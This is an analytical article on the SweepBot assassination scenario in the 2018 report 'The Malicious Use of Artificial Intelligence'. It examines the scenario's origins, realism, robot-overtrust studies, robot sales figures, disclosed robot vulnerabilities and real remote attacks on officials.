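# The SweepBot assassination scenario in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018)

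## The 2018 report and what its SweepBot scenario says

The SweepBot scenario is a three-paragraph piece of fiction in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report of about 100 pages by Brundage, Avin and colleagues on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to do harm. In the scenario, a cleaning robot gets into the German finance ministry in Berlin, finds the minister and explodes. The text imitates an official incident report, with a date, a place and a terse account of the evidence.

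### The workshop and the authors

The report began with a two-day workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Its chairs were Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre on large-scale risks to humanity, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a similar centre in Cambridge. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence helped to organise it. According to *Bad Actors and AI*, the Cambridge centre's short notice about the event, the organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement. The topics they asked guests to consider, which did not include cleaning robots, were automated hacking, targeted propaganda, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and the politics of who owns advanced AI.

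About three dozen people took part in the Oxford meeting, including the security engineer Ross Anderson, the weapons-policy analyst Paul Scharre and the law scholar Rebecca Crootof. The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on risks the speakers thought were underexplored. In the afternoon, participants split into groups to discuss security domains and scenarios, then possible defences. A smaller group met on the second day, agreed that the field needed a research agenda, and voted on which protective measures looked useful and workable. The meeting followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. There is therefore no public record of who thought of the SweepBot scenario or whether it came up in Oxford.

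Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to everyone who had attended and to outside specialists. The work took almost a year, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), a launch post by three of the co-authors. The published report had 26 authors from 14 institutions, according to *How to Prepare for Malicious AI* (2018) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had paid for part of the work. Besides the Oxford and Cambridge centres, the institutions included OpenAI, then a non-profit research company; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights; and the Center for a New American Security, a US think-tank.

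### What the report covers

Brundage and colleagues sort the threats by what an attacker would damage. Digital security concerns the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems. Physical security concerns attacks on people and infrastructure. Political security, the broadest of the three, concerns a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out just policies based on that discussion. The report allows for overlap, since a hacker can cause physical harm and a bomber can have political aims. The SweepBot scenario also overlaps, because it is listed under physical security but its victim is a member of a government.

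The report covers only direct, deliberate misuse, leaving aside wider effects such as lost jobs or the concentration of data in a few companies. It considers only AI that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years, meaning by early 2023. The University of Cambridge's launch statement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gives a longer period. It refers to threats "in the coming decade" and cites co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the next five to ten years.

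Two terms from the report matter for the scenario. A *dual-use* technology can be used for good or harm. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes AI as dual-use and gives an example similar to the SweepBot, a drone that can deliver a parcel by itself and would need few further abilities to deliver a bomb. *Attribution* means finding out who carried out an attack. Without it, the authorities can't punish the attacker or credibly threaten to punish the next one. The report predicts that AI will make attribution harder because a person who sends a machine does not have to be at the scene.

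### The other fictional passages

The scenario appears in a chapter titled "Scenarios", which is mostly a list of 19 kinds of misuse, each described in a few lines, interspersed with four pieces of fiction. The authors offer them as illustrations, not forecasts.

Two of the four scenarios belong to digital security. In the first, Jackie looks after a building's CleanSecure robot, which recognises employees from photographs and sounds the alarm at strangers. Its manufacturer guarantees that nobody can hack it. Jackie likes model trains, and an AI system that has searched her online profile picks an advertisement for a train set as the bait most likely to work on her. She asks for the brochure and opens it, which installs malware that steals her password the next time she logs in to the robot's controls. The scenario ends before anyone has used the password, with the remark that a buyer will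 soon turn up.

The second scenario concerns WannaLaugh, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays). Criminal groups in eastern Europe keep finding new ways to get it into other people's devices with AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to find the ones that break it. Tens of millions of people pay 300 euros each. Software companies send out a counter-attack to remove the ransomware, but the counter-attack disables millions more devices.

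In the political passage, the offender is a government. Avinash Rah, angry about corruption and unpunished cybercrime, posts rants online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The next day a police officer comes for him at work because a "predictive civil disruption system" has marked him as a threat. When he objects, the officer tells Rah that he cannot argue with 99.9% accuracy.

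The report has one fictional scenario about physical security, the SweepBot story. It illustrates the first physical security threat on the report's list, "Terrorist repurposing of commercial AI systems", which covers using ordinary products such as drones or driverless cars to carry explosives or cause crashes. The later threats, which include self-aiming rifles, drone swarms and one person commanding many armed drones, have no story.

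### The scenario, step by step

The heading reads "Incident Interim Report" and, below that, "June 3rd BMF HQ Attack", with no year. BMF stands for *Bundesministerium der Finanzen*, the Federal Ministry of Finance, though the report doesn't explain the abbreviation. "HQ" would be the ministry's main office in Berlin. According to the German Finance Ministry's *The Detlev Rohwedder Building*, this vast block was built as Hermann Göring's aviation ministry, and the finance ministry has occupied it since August 1999.

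The account starts with camera footage of a SweepBot, a fictional brand of office-cleaning robot, entering the ministry's underground car park late one night. It is the same brand the ministry uses. It waits until two of the ministry's robots come through on their regular round, follows them into a service lift, and parks in the utility room with the others. The cameras record the whole approach, but the investigators apparently look at the footage only after the attack. Whoever planned the attack must have known which brand the ministry used, and probably knew the robots' routine.

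It is unclear how long the robot stays in the utility room, because the second paragraph begins only with "On the day of the attack". That day, the intruding robot at first cleans like the others, collecting litter, sweeping corridors and looking after the windows. After "visual detection of the finance minister, Dr. Brenda Gusmile", it stops cleaning and heads straight for her. When it is close enough, a device inside it goes off, killing the minister and wounding nearby staff members.

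The last paragraph is about attribution. Several hundred robots of this make are sold in the Berlin area every week, so the investigators learn very little from the brand alone. With the manufacturer's help, they trace this particular robot to an office supply shop in Potsdam, a city just outside Berlin, where the buyer paid in cash. They have "no further leads".

That weekly sales figure places the scenario in a future with far more robots than there were when the report was written. At 300 a week, one make would sell about 15,600 robots a year in and around Berlin. Brundage and colleagues quote an industry figure of 41,000 service robots sold for professional use in 2015, so the SweepBot's sales in this one area would be more than a third of that total. Service robots are machines that do useful work for people outside factory production, such as cleaning or delivery. The cover story depends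 on robots being this common, because an extra cleaning robot passes unnoticed only in a building where cleaning robots are ordinary.

The ministry had a real bomb scare while the report was in preparation. On 15 March 2017, less than a month after the workshop, a mail room employee found a parcel containing low-grade explosives, and federal police specialists destroyed it in a controlled explosion, according to DW's *Explosive package found at German Finance Ministry* (2017). A police source told reporters that it had come from Greece. Brundage and colleagues do not mention the parcel, and their choice of ministry may have nothing to do with it.

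### The names

The murdered minister does not match anyone in office at the time. Wolfgang Schäuble was finance minister during the workshop, Peter Altmaier was acting minister when the report came out, and no woman had ever held the post. The minister's name is an anagram, as is the name of the man the police arrest in the political passage.

| Name in the fiction | Author of the report | Letters of both names, in order |
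|---|---|---|
| Brenda Gusmile | Miles Brundage | A B D E E G I L M N R S U |
| Avinash Rah | Shahar Avin | A A A H H I N R S V |

Both are exact anagrams. Brundage and Avin chaired the workshop and are the report's two corresponding authors. This looks like a private joke in which one lead author dies and the other goes to jail. The report doesn't comment on the names, so the only evidence is the letters, but two exact matches with those two people are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

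### What the text leaves out

The investigators in the scenario name no suspect or group, mention no claim of responsibility, and do not speculate about a motive for killing the minister. The word "terrorist" comes from the line above the scenario, and the incident report itself does not rule out a foreign government or a personal enemy.

The scenario also doesn't specify how the robot recognized the minister. "Visual detection" implies a camera and little else. The robot could have used the minister's face, clothing, or a combination of cues. Face recognition is the natural guess, since the CleanSecure robot a few pages earlier identifies staff from photographs. SecurityWeek reported that guess as part of the plot.

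Somebody must also have put a bomb in the robot and programmed it to look for one person, but the scenario leaves out who made these changes, how much skill they required and how long they took. The attacker bought this robot. It was not one of the ministry's own, and there is no sign that anyone broke into the ministry's computers or took control of a robot remotely. OpenAI's launch post is therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, in describing "malicious actors hacking a cleaning robot". A buyer who rewrites the software of his own machine has hacked it in a broad sense, but most readers will picture a remote takeover, which is closer to what Jackie's stolen password makes possible. The two kinds of attack call for different defences, because better protection of the ministry's network would not have stopped a robot that arrived from outside and joined the others.

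The scenario's oddest gap is that it doesn't mention what the bomb was made of or where the material came from. The investigators trace the robot to the shop that sold it and then report that they have no more leads. A real inquiry would try to identify and trace the explosive early on, and Brundage and colleagues themselves describe the controls on explosive materials in developed countries as "reasonably effective". The scenario's heading does call it an interim report, so the laboratory results could still be pending.

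## What the scenario was meant to show, and how much a story can show

At the start of the "Scenarios" chapter, Brundage and colleagues say they chose the examples to illustrate how the properties of AI they had listed as important for security "could play out in different contexts". They add that the scenarios are not "definitive forecasts". Some might not be technically possible within five years, and others might never happen even if they became possible. They also warn that the list is incomplete, because people will invent misuses that nobody has foreseen.

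This claim is modest, and it could be true even if nothing like the SweepBot attack ever happens. The chapter gives no probability for the attack and doesn't explain why the scenario for this threat uses a cleaning robot, when the line above it mentions only drones and driverless vehicles.

Avin, one of the 2018 report's two lead authors, later discussed fiction in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (2024), a survey of ways to think about where AI may lead. Avin credits novels and films with broadening horizons and raising hard ethical questions, but also thinks they can fix people's minds on extreme or misleading futures. One cause is a "pressure to embody": audiences follow AI more easily when it has a body, so robots get attention at the expense of algorithms and networks. The passage doesn't mention the SweepBot, but a cleaning robot with a bomb is easier to picture than most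 of the other misuses in the 2018 report.

### Which properties of AI the scenario illustrates

The report lists six properties. The scenario illustrates some of them much better than others.

| Property of AI | How far the SweepBot scenario illustrates it |
|---|---|
| Dual use | Well: the weapon is an ordinary cleaning robot from a shop |
| Efficiency and scale (cheaper or faster than people, and easy to multiply) | Hardly: one robot attacks one person |
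| Ability beyond the human level | Not at all: any guard could recognise the minister and walk up to her |
| Anonymity and psychological distance | Very well: the attacker is absent and unidentified |
| Rapid spread of software and know-how | By implication: a customer has made a shop-bought robot hunt for a person |
| New weaknesses, such as images that fool a recognition system | Not at all: nobody tricks an AI system |

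The SweepBot scenario most closely matches the report's point about anonymity, and is more or less a fictional version of the example used to explain it. Brundage and colleagues describe an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon instead of a handgun, and so need not be at the scene or look at the victim. They think not having to look could matter a great deal. Military drone operators still have to watch their targets, and many develop post-traumatic stress, so a machine that removes the need to watch might make more people willing to attack. The scenario can't illustrate this effect on attackers, because the attacker never appears.

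The report also predicts that AI will make attacks more finely targeted. The SweepBot fits this prediction in picking one person out of a ministry, but its bomb also wounds the staff around her.

### What the robot adds

Much of the plot needs no AI. A person has to find out which robots the ministry uses, buy one, obtain an explosive and hide it inside. The proximity trigger is old technology. The robot needs AI to move through the building, behave like the other cleaners and recognise the minister. The manufacturer has already solved the first two problems, so the attacker only has to add the recognition and a new instruction. Brundage and colleagues point out that in 2018 anyone could easily find open-source software for face detection, navigation and planning.

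Someone who wanted to kill a minister could also go in person or post a bomb. An assassin who goes in person can adapt to events, but has to get past security and will probably be caught or killed. A parcel keeps the sender at a distance, but it cannot search for the victim, and someone else may intercept or open it. The real parcel bomb sent to the same ministry in March 2017 got no further than the mail room. The SweepBot keeps the attacker as far away as a parcel does, but it can search for the victim and wait among similar machines until she appears.

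### Where someone could have stopped it

In the report, a *point of control* is a place where somebody could make an attack harder. For physical attacks, Brundage and colleagues discuss manufacturers, distributors, the software supply chain, users, governments, physical defences and the supply of explosives.

After the attack in the scenario, the manufacturer's records are good enough to trace the robot to a single shop. A manufacturer could also act before an attack by making its products harder to tamper with, and the report suggests minimum standards for this. The authors thought such standards were feasible for consumer drones because one company, DJI, held about 70% of that market.

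Investigators could trace the robot only as far as the shop, because the buyer paid cash. Requiring shops to identify the people who buy robots would have helped the police after the explosion, and the fear of being traced might have deterred the attacker, but it would not have stopped this robot once it was on its way. Brundage and colleagues consider something similar for "potentially lethal drones", and compare it to the restrictions on guns and on the ingredients of illegal drugs. A cleaning robot does not look lethal, though, and shops would have to record the name of every ordinary buyer to catch one assassin, who could still steal a robot, buy one second-hand or send somebody else.

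When the report came out, rules for robot users mainly covered drones. Many countries required owners to register some kinds of drone, and Americans registered more than 670,000 in 2016 and 2017. Governments and manufacturers also programmed no-fly zones into drones to keep them away from places such as airports. The report concedes that drones are not the only robots that could hurt people. The physical defences it describes, which include radar, lasers and nets, also suit drones better than a robot like SweepBot, which enters through the car park and takes the lift. The ministry needed to keep a list of its own robots and have someone count them, which would have been much cheaper.

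The software supply chain offers little control over an attacker who can use open-source code. Brundage and colleagues expect arms-control talks between governments to do little against determined non-state groups.

That leaves the explosive, which developed countries already control reasonably well, according to the report. Security services also uncover many plots, some when the plotters try to buy dangerous materials. If that is right, the explosive was probably the riskiest purchase in the plan. Controls on explosives can also catch people before an attack, and they work whether the bomb travels by robot, parcel or car. The scenario draws attention to the sale of robots, but the report's own analysis gives a stronger reason to look at the sale of explosives.

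### The trouble with detail

In *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*, Finn (2025) argues persuasively that writing a detailed scenario exposes consequences a general discussion would miss, because the storyteller has to decide who will own a new technology, who will pay for it and where people will install it. For example, the cash sale in Potsdam in the SweepBot scenario prompts readers to ask how the terrorist paid, which the general phrase "terrorist repurposing of commercial AI systems" does not.

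The drawback is that detail makes a story feel more likely while making it less likely. The probability that two events both happen cannot exceed the probability of either event. In 1983 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman published experiments in which people's estimates broke this rule. One group of students estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second event is a special case of the first, yet its average estimate was higher, at 3.1% against 2.2%.

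Professionals did no better. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group put the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a break at 0.47%.

Some of this gap may be reasonable, since different people gave the two figures. A forecaster who reads only about a diplomatic break may not think of Poland as a route to it, and the longer version supplies that route. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that something is feasible. They object to using scenarios as the main way to judge probability, which they say "can be highly misleading". It is easy to picture a plan succeeding through a chain of likely steps, but few people picture the many unlikely mishaps, any one of which could make it fail.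 In the SweepBot scenario, for example, no guard notices an extra robot, the lift works, and the minister comes within view.

The chance that an attack succeeds falls quickly as the number of necessary steps grows. Suppose that this one has six: the attacker buys the robot without being identified, obtains a working bomb, gets the robot into the car park, has it pass unnoticed among the others, has it recognise the minister, and has it reach her before anyone intervenes. If each step has an 80% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, and the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. At 90% a step the result is 53%, and at 50% it is under 2%. Independence is doubtful, because an attacker who is competent at one step is probably competent at others, which would raise the overall chance. These results also assume that someone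 attempts the attack, so they would have to be multiplied by the chance that anyone tries.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier calls a story of this kind a "movie-plot threat", which he defined in New Internationalist as "an overly specific attack scenario". His main worry is wasted money. In *Terrorists Don't Do Movie Plots*, Schneier (2005) argues that defending against a particular plot works only if the defenders guess right. If a government spends billions guarding underground trains, terrorists can bomb a bus. He would rather pay for intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help whatever the plot. Boing Boing (2009) quoted him on asking science-fiction writers to imagine attacks. The far-fetched ideas come last and are the most vivid, he said, so people remember them and overestimate them. A ministry that banned cleaning robots after reading about the SweepBot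 would be making the mistake Schneier describes, since the next attacker could use a delivery robot.

The scenario can be defended as an example of a whole class of attacks, in which somebody uses a commercial robot to carry a bomb to a chosen victim. The class also includes attacks with drones or delivery robots, on other victims and in other cities. It is at least as probable as any one of its members, by the same rule that Tversky and Kahneman's subjects broke. This fits the paper's stated aim and is a sound defence of the scenario as an illustration, but it doesn't establish how probable the class is, and it depends on readers generalising from the example. Schneier allows for something similar in a blog post of August 2016, tagged "movie-plot threats", where he called one scenario too specific to defend against but added that police everywhere need training in scenarios of that general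 type.

Jackson and Frelinger propose a more practical test in *Emerging Threats and Security Planning* (2009), a paper from the RAND research institute. They first ask whether existing security work already covers a new threat as one of the "lesser included cases" of a familiar one. If so, planners can deal with it there, and if not, they should rank it by how easily an attacker could carry it out. The SweepBot's bomb is a familiar threat, and the usual controls on explosives apply to it. A machine that staff ignore and that can search a building for one person is harder to cover with existing precautions, so by this test its importance depends mostly on how easy it would be to make.

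### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

Three months before the report came out, a short film started a public argument about a similar threat. In *Slaughterbots*, released in November 2017, tiny drones with face recognition and explosive charges kill politicians and student activists. The Future of Life Institute funded the film, and the main person behind it was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that researchers were failing to get their worries across. A senior American defence official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films, but Russell was not worried about that. He wanted to show that such weapons could become weapons of mass destruction, because an attacker can launch as many as he likes. The film is mainly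 about scale, which the SweepBot scenario hardly touches.

Paul Scharre, a co-author of the report, thought the film was misleading. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he wrote that its polish helped hide its "leaps of logic". Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce lethal micro-drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. Scharre called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful", and said that chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. But he also thought nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons.

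Russell and three colleagues answered in January 2018. They still thought autonomous weapons could plausibly become weapons of mass destruction, and said history did not support Scharre's doubts about a ban. Scharre's last reply appeared in IEEE Spectrum (2018) in February, the month of the report. By then he saw little disagreement about what was technically feasible, and thought the dispute was about how governments and other institutions would react. In an extract from the same reply, *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), he predicts more drone attacks by non-state groups, at larger scales and with more autonomy, though probably not on the scale of mass destruction. Choussat (2026) has since restated the film-makers' side, arguing that most of the technology for small autonomous weapons already exists, but this leaves the question about institutions open.

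The SweepBot scenario needs none of Scharre's four assumptions. The attacker buys one civilian robot and gets it past one ministry's defences, without military weapons or a coordinated campaign. This is much closer to the crude, home-made attack that Scharre thought nobody could rule out.

Russell's interview with Crowder also casts doubt on whether the SweepBot needed to be autonomous. He said that a drone able to fly into a building, find a particular person by face and hand over a rose would take only a few months to build, but that anyone making weapons in small quantities might as well pilot them, and there was "no real reason to make them autonomous". The scenario's attacker used only one SweepBot. A person steering it through a camera could have found the minister without recognition software, and would probably have coped better with a closed door. But a remote pilot has to watch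 the victim up to the end and needs a signal, which can fail inside a large building and which investigators might trace. The best reason to make the SweepBot autonomous is to protect the attacker, since a human pilot could probably have killed the minister just as well.

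## How realistic the scenario was and is

Nobody in the scenario stops the robot on its way to the minister. That is plausible if people tend to *overtrust* robots, meaning they trust them more than the evidence warrants. Brundage and colleagues thought in 2018 that there was "some evidence" of this, and their references include an experiment in which a robot tried to get into a building where it did not belong.

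### Would people let the robot in?

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers left a small wheeled robot at the locked doors of two Harvard student dormitories on evenings in March 2016. Signs at the doors warned residents against letting strangers in behind them. When someone approached, the robot asked in a synthetic voice, "Would you let me in?" A hidden researcher steered the robot, which could get through only if somebody opened the door. In some trials the robot asked to be let out instead. In others it carried a box of cookies and the name of Robot Grub, a fictitious delivery company. The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people.

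| Who came to the door | Helped the plain robot out | Helped the plain robot in | Helped the "delivery" robot in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4 of 10 | 3 of 16 | 16 of 21 |
| A group | 1 of 1 | 10 of 14 | 8 of 10 |

People on their own mostly left the plain robot outside, but they were about four times as likely to let it in when it had the cookies. Groups usually let it in whatever it looked like.

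The samples are small. With 3 helpers out of 16, the true rate for people on their own could plausibly be from about 4% to 46%. Booth and colleagues conclude that individuals were as likely to help the robot leave as enter, because the difference between 4 of 10 and 3 of 16 was not statistically significant. That doesn't follow, since so few trials could easily miss a real difference.

The best-known result is that people helped the robot in 13 of the 15 trials in which somebody mentioned, at the door or in an interview afterwards, that it might be a bomb (7 of 8 individuals and 6 of 7 groups). They helped it in 29 of the 57 trials in which nobody mentioned a bomb. Booth and colleagues suggest that residents may have assumed someone else, such as the security guard, would deal with the danger.

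The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.078), and the interview questions may have contributed to it. According to the paper, the researchers asked people who had helped the robot what concerns or hesitations they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. Some of those who let the robot in may have first thought of a bomb when they were asked about their concerns.

The experiment also didn't test a human stranger at the same doors, so it can't show that people trust robots more than they trust each other. The paper cites a 1999 test in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

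The SweepBot doesn't ask anyone for help. The staff only have to leave it alone, so the people at Harvard who refused to help are more informative than those who agreed. Many walked past, and some said they "saw no harm in leaving it". The Harvard paper describes one person who ran to fetch the guard, but the researchers didn't systematically count how many people raised the alarm.

The students in Booth and colleagues' study found the robot a novelty, and some of them filmed it for Snapchat. Ministry staff who saw cleaning robots every day might pay even less attention to one more. But a ministry also has guards whose job is to notice such things, and Booth and colleagues leave open whether their robot would have succeeded at a high-security site.

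Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech got a more extreme result from a mock fire. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), they recruited 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. The robot went to the wrong room first with some volunteers, and with others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and set off the alarm, and the robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in through. All the volunteers followed it, even those who had seen it perform badly; Booth and colleagues put the number who followed at 26. When the robot made obvious mistakes during the emergency, people began to question it, but some still obeyed when it sent them towards a dark room blocked by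 furniture.

Unlike people in an ordinary corridor, people in smoke have a reason to follow anything that seems to be heading for an exit. The same researchers note that in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

Later work has not settled how far the finding extends. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), a follow-up to the Georgia Tech research, says that "many factors were left unexplored" and proposes virtual reality because physical emergencies are hard to stage. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) treats overtrust as a known risk and as one reason to build robots that stay out of people's way during an evacuation instead of leading it. Both papers concern evacuations rather than an unauthorized robot entering an office.

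### The robots on sale

The SweepBot's imagined sales of 15,600 a year around Berlin equal 38% of all the professional service robots sold worldwide in 2015, according to figures from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. The same sales would be about 6% of the almost 250,000 sold in 2025 (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

However, most of those robots do not clean. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints the International Federation of Robotics' announcement, puts transport robots first, with 47% of sales, and cleaning robots third, behind hospitality. The federation's earlier releases count professional cleaning robots separately. *Staff Shortage Boosts Service Robots* reports almost 6,900 sold worldwide in 2022, less than half the number of SweepBots sold around one city in the scenario. *Sales of Service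 Robots up 30% Worldwide* reports almost 12,000 for 2023, and *Service Robots See Global Growth Boom* reports more than 25,000 for 2024.

These numbers aren't comparable from year to year. The release for 2023 reports 4% growth, which implies about 11,500 robots in 2022, not 6,900. The release for 2024 reports 34% growth, which implies nearly 19,000 in 2023, not 12,000. The federation surveys a different sample of suppliers each year, doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry, and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. The 38% and the 6% are therefore rough as well.

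Household robots come much closer to the scenario's figure. The federation counted almost 34.2 million consumer robots sold in 2025, mainly for domestic jobs. If people everywhere bought them at the same rate, Berlin, with about 3.8 million inhabitants, would buy roughly 16,000 a year, or 300 a week. The same calculation for professional robots of every kind gives about two a week. A rich city presumably buys more than its share, but two a week is very far below the scenario's figure. That figure now looks reasonable for home vacuum cleaners and far too high for a single make of office robot.

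"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" anticipated more robots, as did the International Federation of Robotics. The federation's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) forecast sales of just over a million professional service robots in 2022. The federation later counted 158,000 sales for that year, although changes in its sample may explain part of the difference. The 2019 summary also noted that floor-cleaning robots, already common in homes, were "still less accepted in professional environments".

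Today's commercial cleaning robots do fewer jobs than the SweepBot and mostly clean floors. Some models sweep, scrub, vacuum and mop, and some can take lifts in buildings where the lifts are connected to the robots. They detect people to avoid hitting them, but don't need to identify anyone to clean a floor. The SweepBot also collected litter and looked after windows, which calls for something like an arm. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoid robots sold in 2025, and said that most uses were still specialised and often needed a human operator.

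Recognising a particular person is an older and easier capability. Amazon's Astro, a home robot launched in 2021, could learn household members' faces and look for one of them to deliver a reminder.

The federation classifies robots by task rather than by building in its public figures, so these don't show how many clean government offices. In the RAND paper *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) would normally permit vacuuming robots in offices, but would add rules for sensitive places such as military bases. They would ban the robots from exceptionally critical sites, such as military command centres and the Oval Office, because of the risk of spying and sabotage. Their examples don't include a finance ministry, which could reasonably go in either of the first two groups.

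### Hijacked robots

In February 2026, software engineer Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he found DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and drawn up floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

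DJI fixed the main fault on 11 February, according to Brecher's *DJI Romo* (2026), but TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reported that the company was still patching other weaknesses. By March DJI was calling the problem fixed and had promised Azdoufal $30,000, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026).

News reports focused on the remote takeover of other people's vacuums, which is what many readers wrongly see in the SweepBot scenario. Azdoufal's original aim was closer to the scenario. He had bought a cleaning robot and used an AI coding assistant to make it obey his own controls. Brundage and colleagues expected such skills to spread, and hobbyists did not have this kind of help in 2018.

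Researchers have found serious flaws in workplace robots too. In 2022 the security company Cynerio disclosed five flaws in Aethon's TUG, a robot that carries medicines and supplies around hospitals and uses the lifts. An attacker could have taken control of the robots and seen through their cameras. Aethon issued fixes. In 2025 an independent researcher reported that outsiders could redirect delivery robots made by Pudu, a large Chinese manufacturer. Pudu then fixed the flaw.

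Vermeer and colleagues expect worse if highly capable AI can hijack robots in large numbers. They write that a criminal might command "home or office robots" to intimidate or assault a chosen person, with less risk of being injured or identified. Their main remedy is to give each robot only the abilities its job requires because, they argue, a hacked Roomba can do much less harm than a hacked humanoid. That is true of harm a robot does with its own body, but less so of the SweepBot, which kills with a bomb and only needs wheels to get close. Their advice to physically protect robots against people who add dangerous equipment fits the scenario better.

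### What attackers have done

Since 2016, police, rebels and governments have used machines to attack particular people from a distance. In the best-documented cases, a person steered the machine or fired its weapon.

The closest real event to the SweepBot's final approach happened in Dallas in July 2016, when police cornered a gunman who had killed five officers and used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive charge to kill him. Both robots carried a bomb along the ground towards one person inside a building, but an officer steered the one in Dallas, and it was police equipment that people knew the police had sent.

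On 4 August 2018, six months after the report came out, two drones carrying explosives blew up near a military parade in Caracas where Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, was speaking. They missed Maduro but injured seven soldiers. The attackers used commercial drones with human pilots, so this was a real case of the threat named above the scenario in the report, the repurposing of commercial machines. The government blamed domestic opponents and Colombia and announced its first arrests the next day, so distance didn't keep the accused anonymous for long.

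The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist, in November 2020 resembles the SweepBot attack more closely in its choice of victim. A New York Times investigation in 2021 reported that Israeli agents had mounted a machine gun on a parked pickup truck, and that a sniper in another country fired it over a satellite link. Software corrected for the signal delay and the truck's shaking. Iranian officials said the gun had used face recognition, but the newspaper reported that a person identified Fakhrizadeh and fired. The bullets hit him but not his wife, who was beside him. The operation took a state intelligence service months to prepare.

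In November 2021, drones carrying explosives struck the Baghdad home of Iraq's prime minister, Mustafa al-Kadhimi. He survived, but several of his guards were hurt. Officials suspected militias close to Iran, and public accounts don't establish how much of the flight a pilot controlled. As in the scenario, the target was a senior member of the government and no one claimed responsibility.

Two later attacks, like the scenario, hid weapons in ordinary objects. In December 2024 a bomb hidden in an electric scooter killed the Russian general Igor Kirillov outside a Moscow apartment block. Ukrainian security sources said their service had done it. The scooter was parked, and somebody watching through a camera set off the bomb. Russia had a suspect in custody within about a day. In June 2025 the same service attacked aircraft at Russian air bases with more than 100 drones, launched from wooden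 cabins on lorries parked nearby. People piloted the drones with some help from software.

None of these attackers used a commercial ground robot. Both armies in Ukraine send ground vehicles with explosives against enemy positions, but those are military weapons with human operators, and they do not look like cleaning robots. Vermeer and colleagues describe violence by hijacked home and office robots only as a possibility and give no past examples.

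The record so far supports Russell's remark that people who make weapons in small quantities might as well pilot them. It only weakly supports the prediction that remote attacks are hard to trace. Investigators quickly named suspects in the Caracas and Moscow attacks, while no one claimed responsibility for the Baghdad attack.

### The scenario in 2018, 2023 and 2026

The table below includes February 2023 because the report's five-year horizon ended then. It leaves out the bomb because progress in robotics doesn't make explosives easier to get.

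| Step in the scenario | February 2018 | February 2023 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary customer buys an office-cleaning robot | Possible, but a rare purchase | Possible, with several thousand sold a year worldwide | Possible, with tens of thousands sold a year |
| Staff take one more robot for granted | Very unlikely in an office | Unlikely outside the few buildings with several robots | Plausible where robots are routine, doubtful in a typical ministry |
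| The robot moves between floors | Hospital delivery robots did this | Some cleaning robots did too | Yes, in suitably equipped buildings |
| It collects litter, sweeps and looks after windows | No | No | Not as a common commercial product |
| It recognises one person and approaches her | The software existed, but combining it with a robot took skill | A home robot on sale could do it | Yes, and AI coding tools reduce the skill required |

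The scenario was more a forecast about ordinary offices than about AI, because the recognition software already existed in 2018 but offices did not yet have large numbers of identical robots. By 2023 a consumer product included such software, but offices still lacked the robots, so the scenario as written was not yet possible.

A robot that only scrubbed floors would serve the plot equally well, so the lack of a machine that also cleans windows is not a serious objection to the scenario now. The number of robots is a serious objection, because a third cleaning robot would stand out in a building that has only two. At present, an extra robot is more likely to go unnoticed in an airport, hospital or warehouse than in the corridor outside a finance minister's office.

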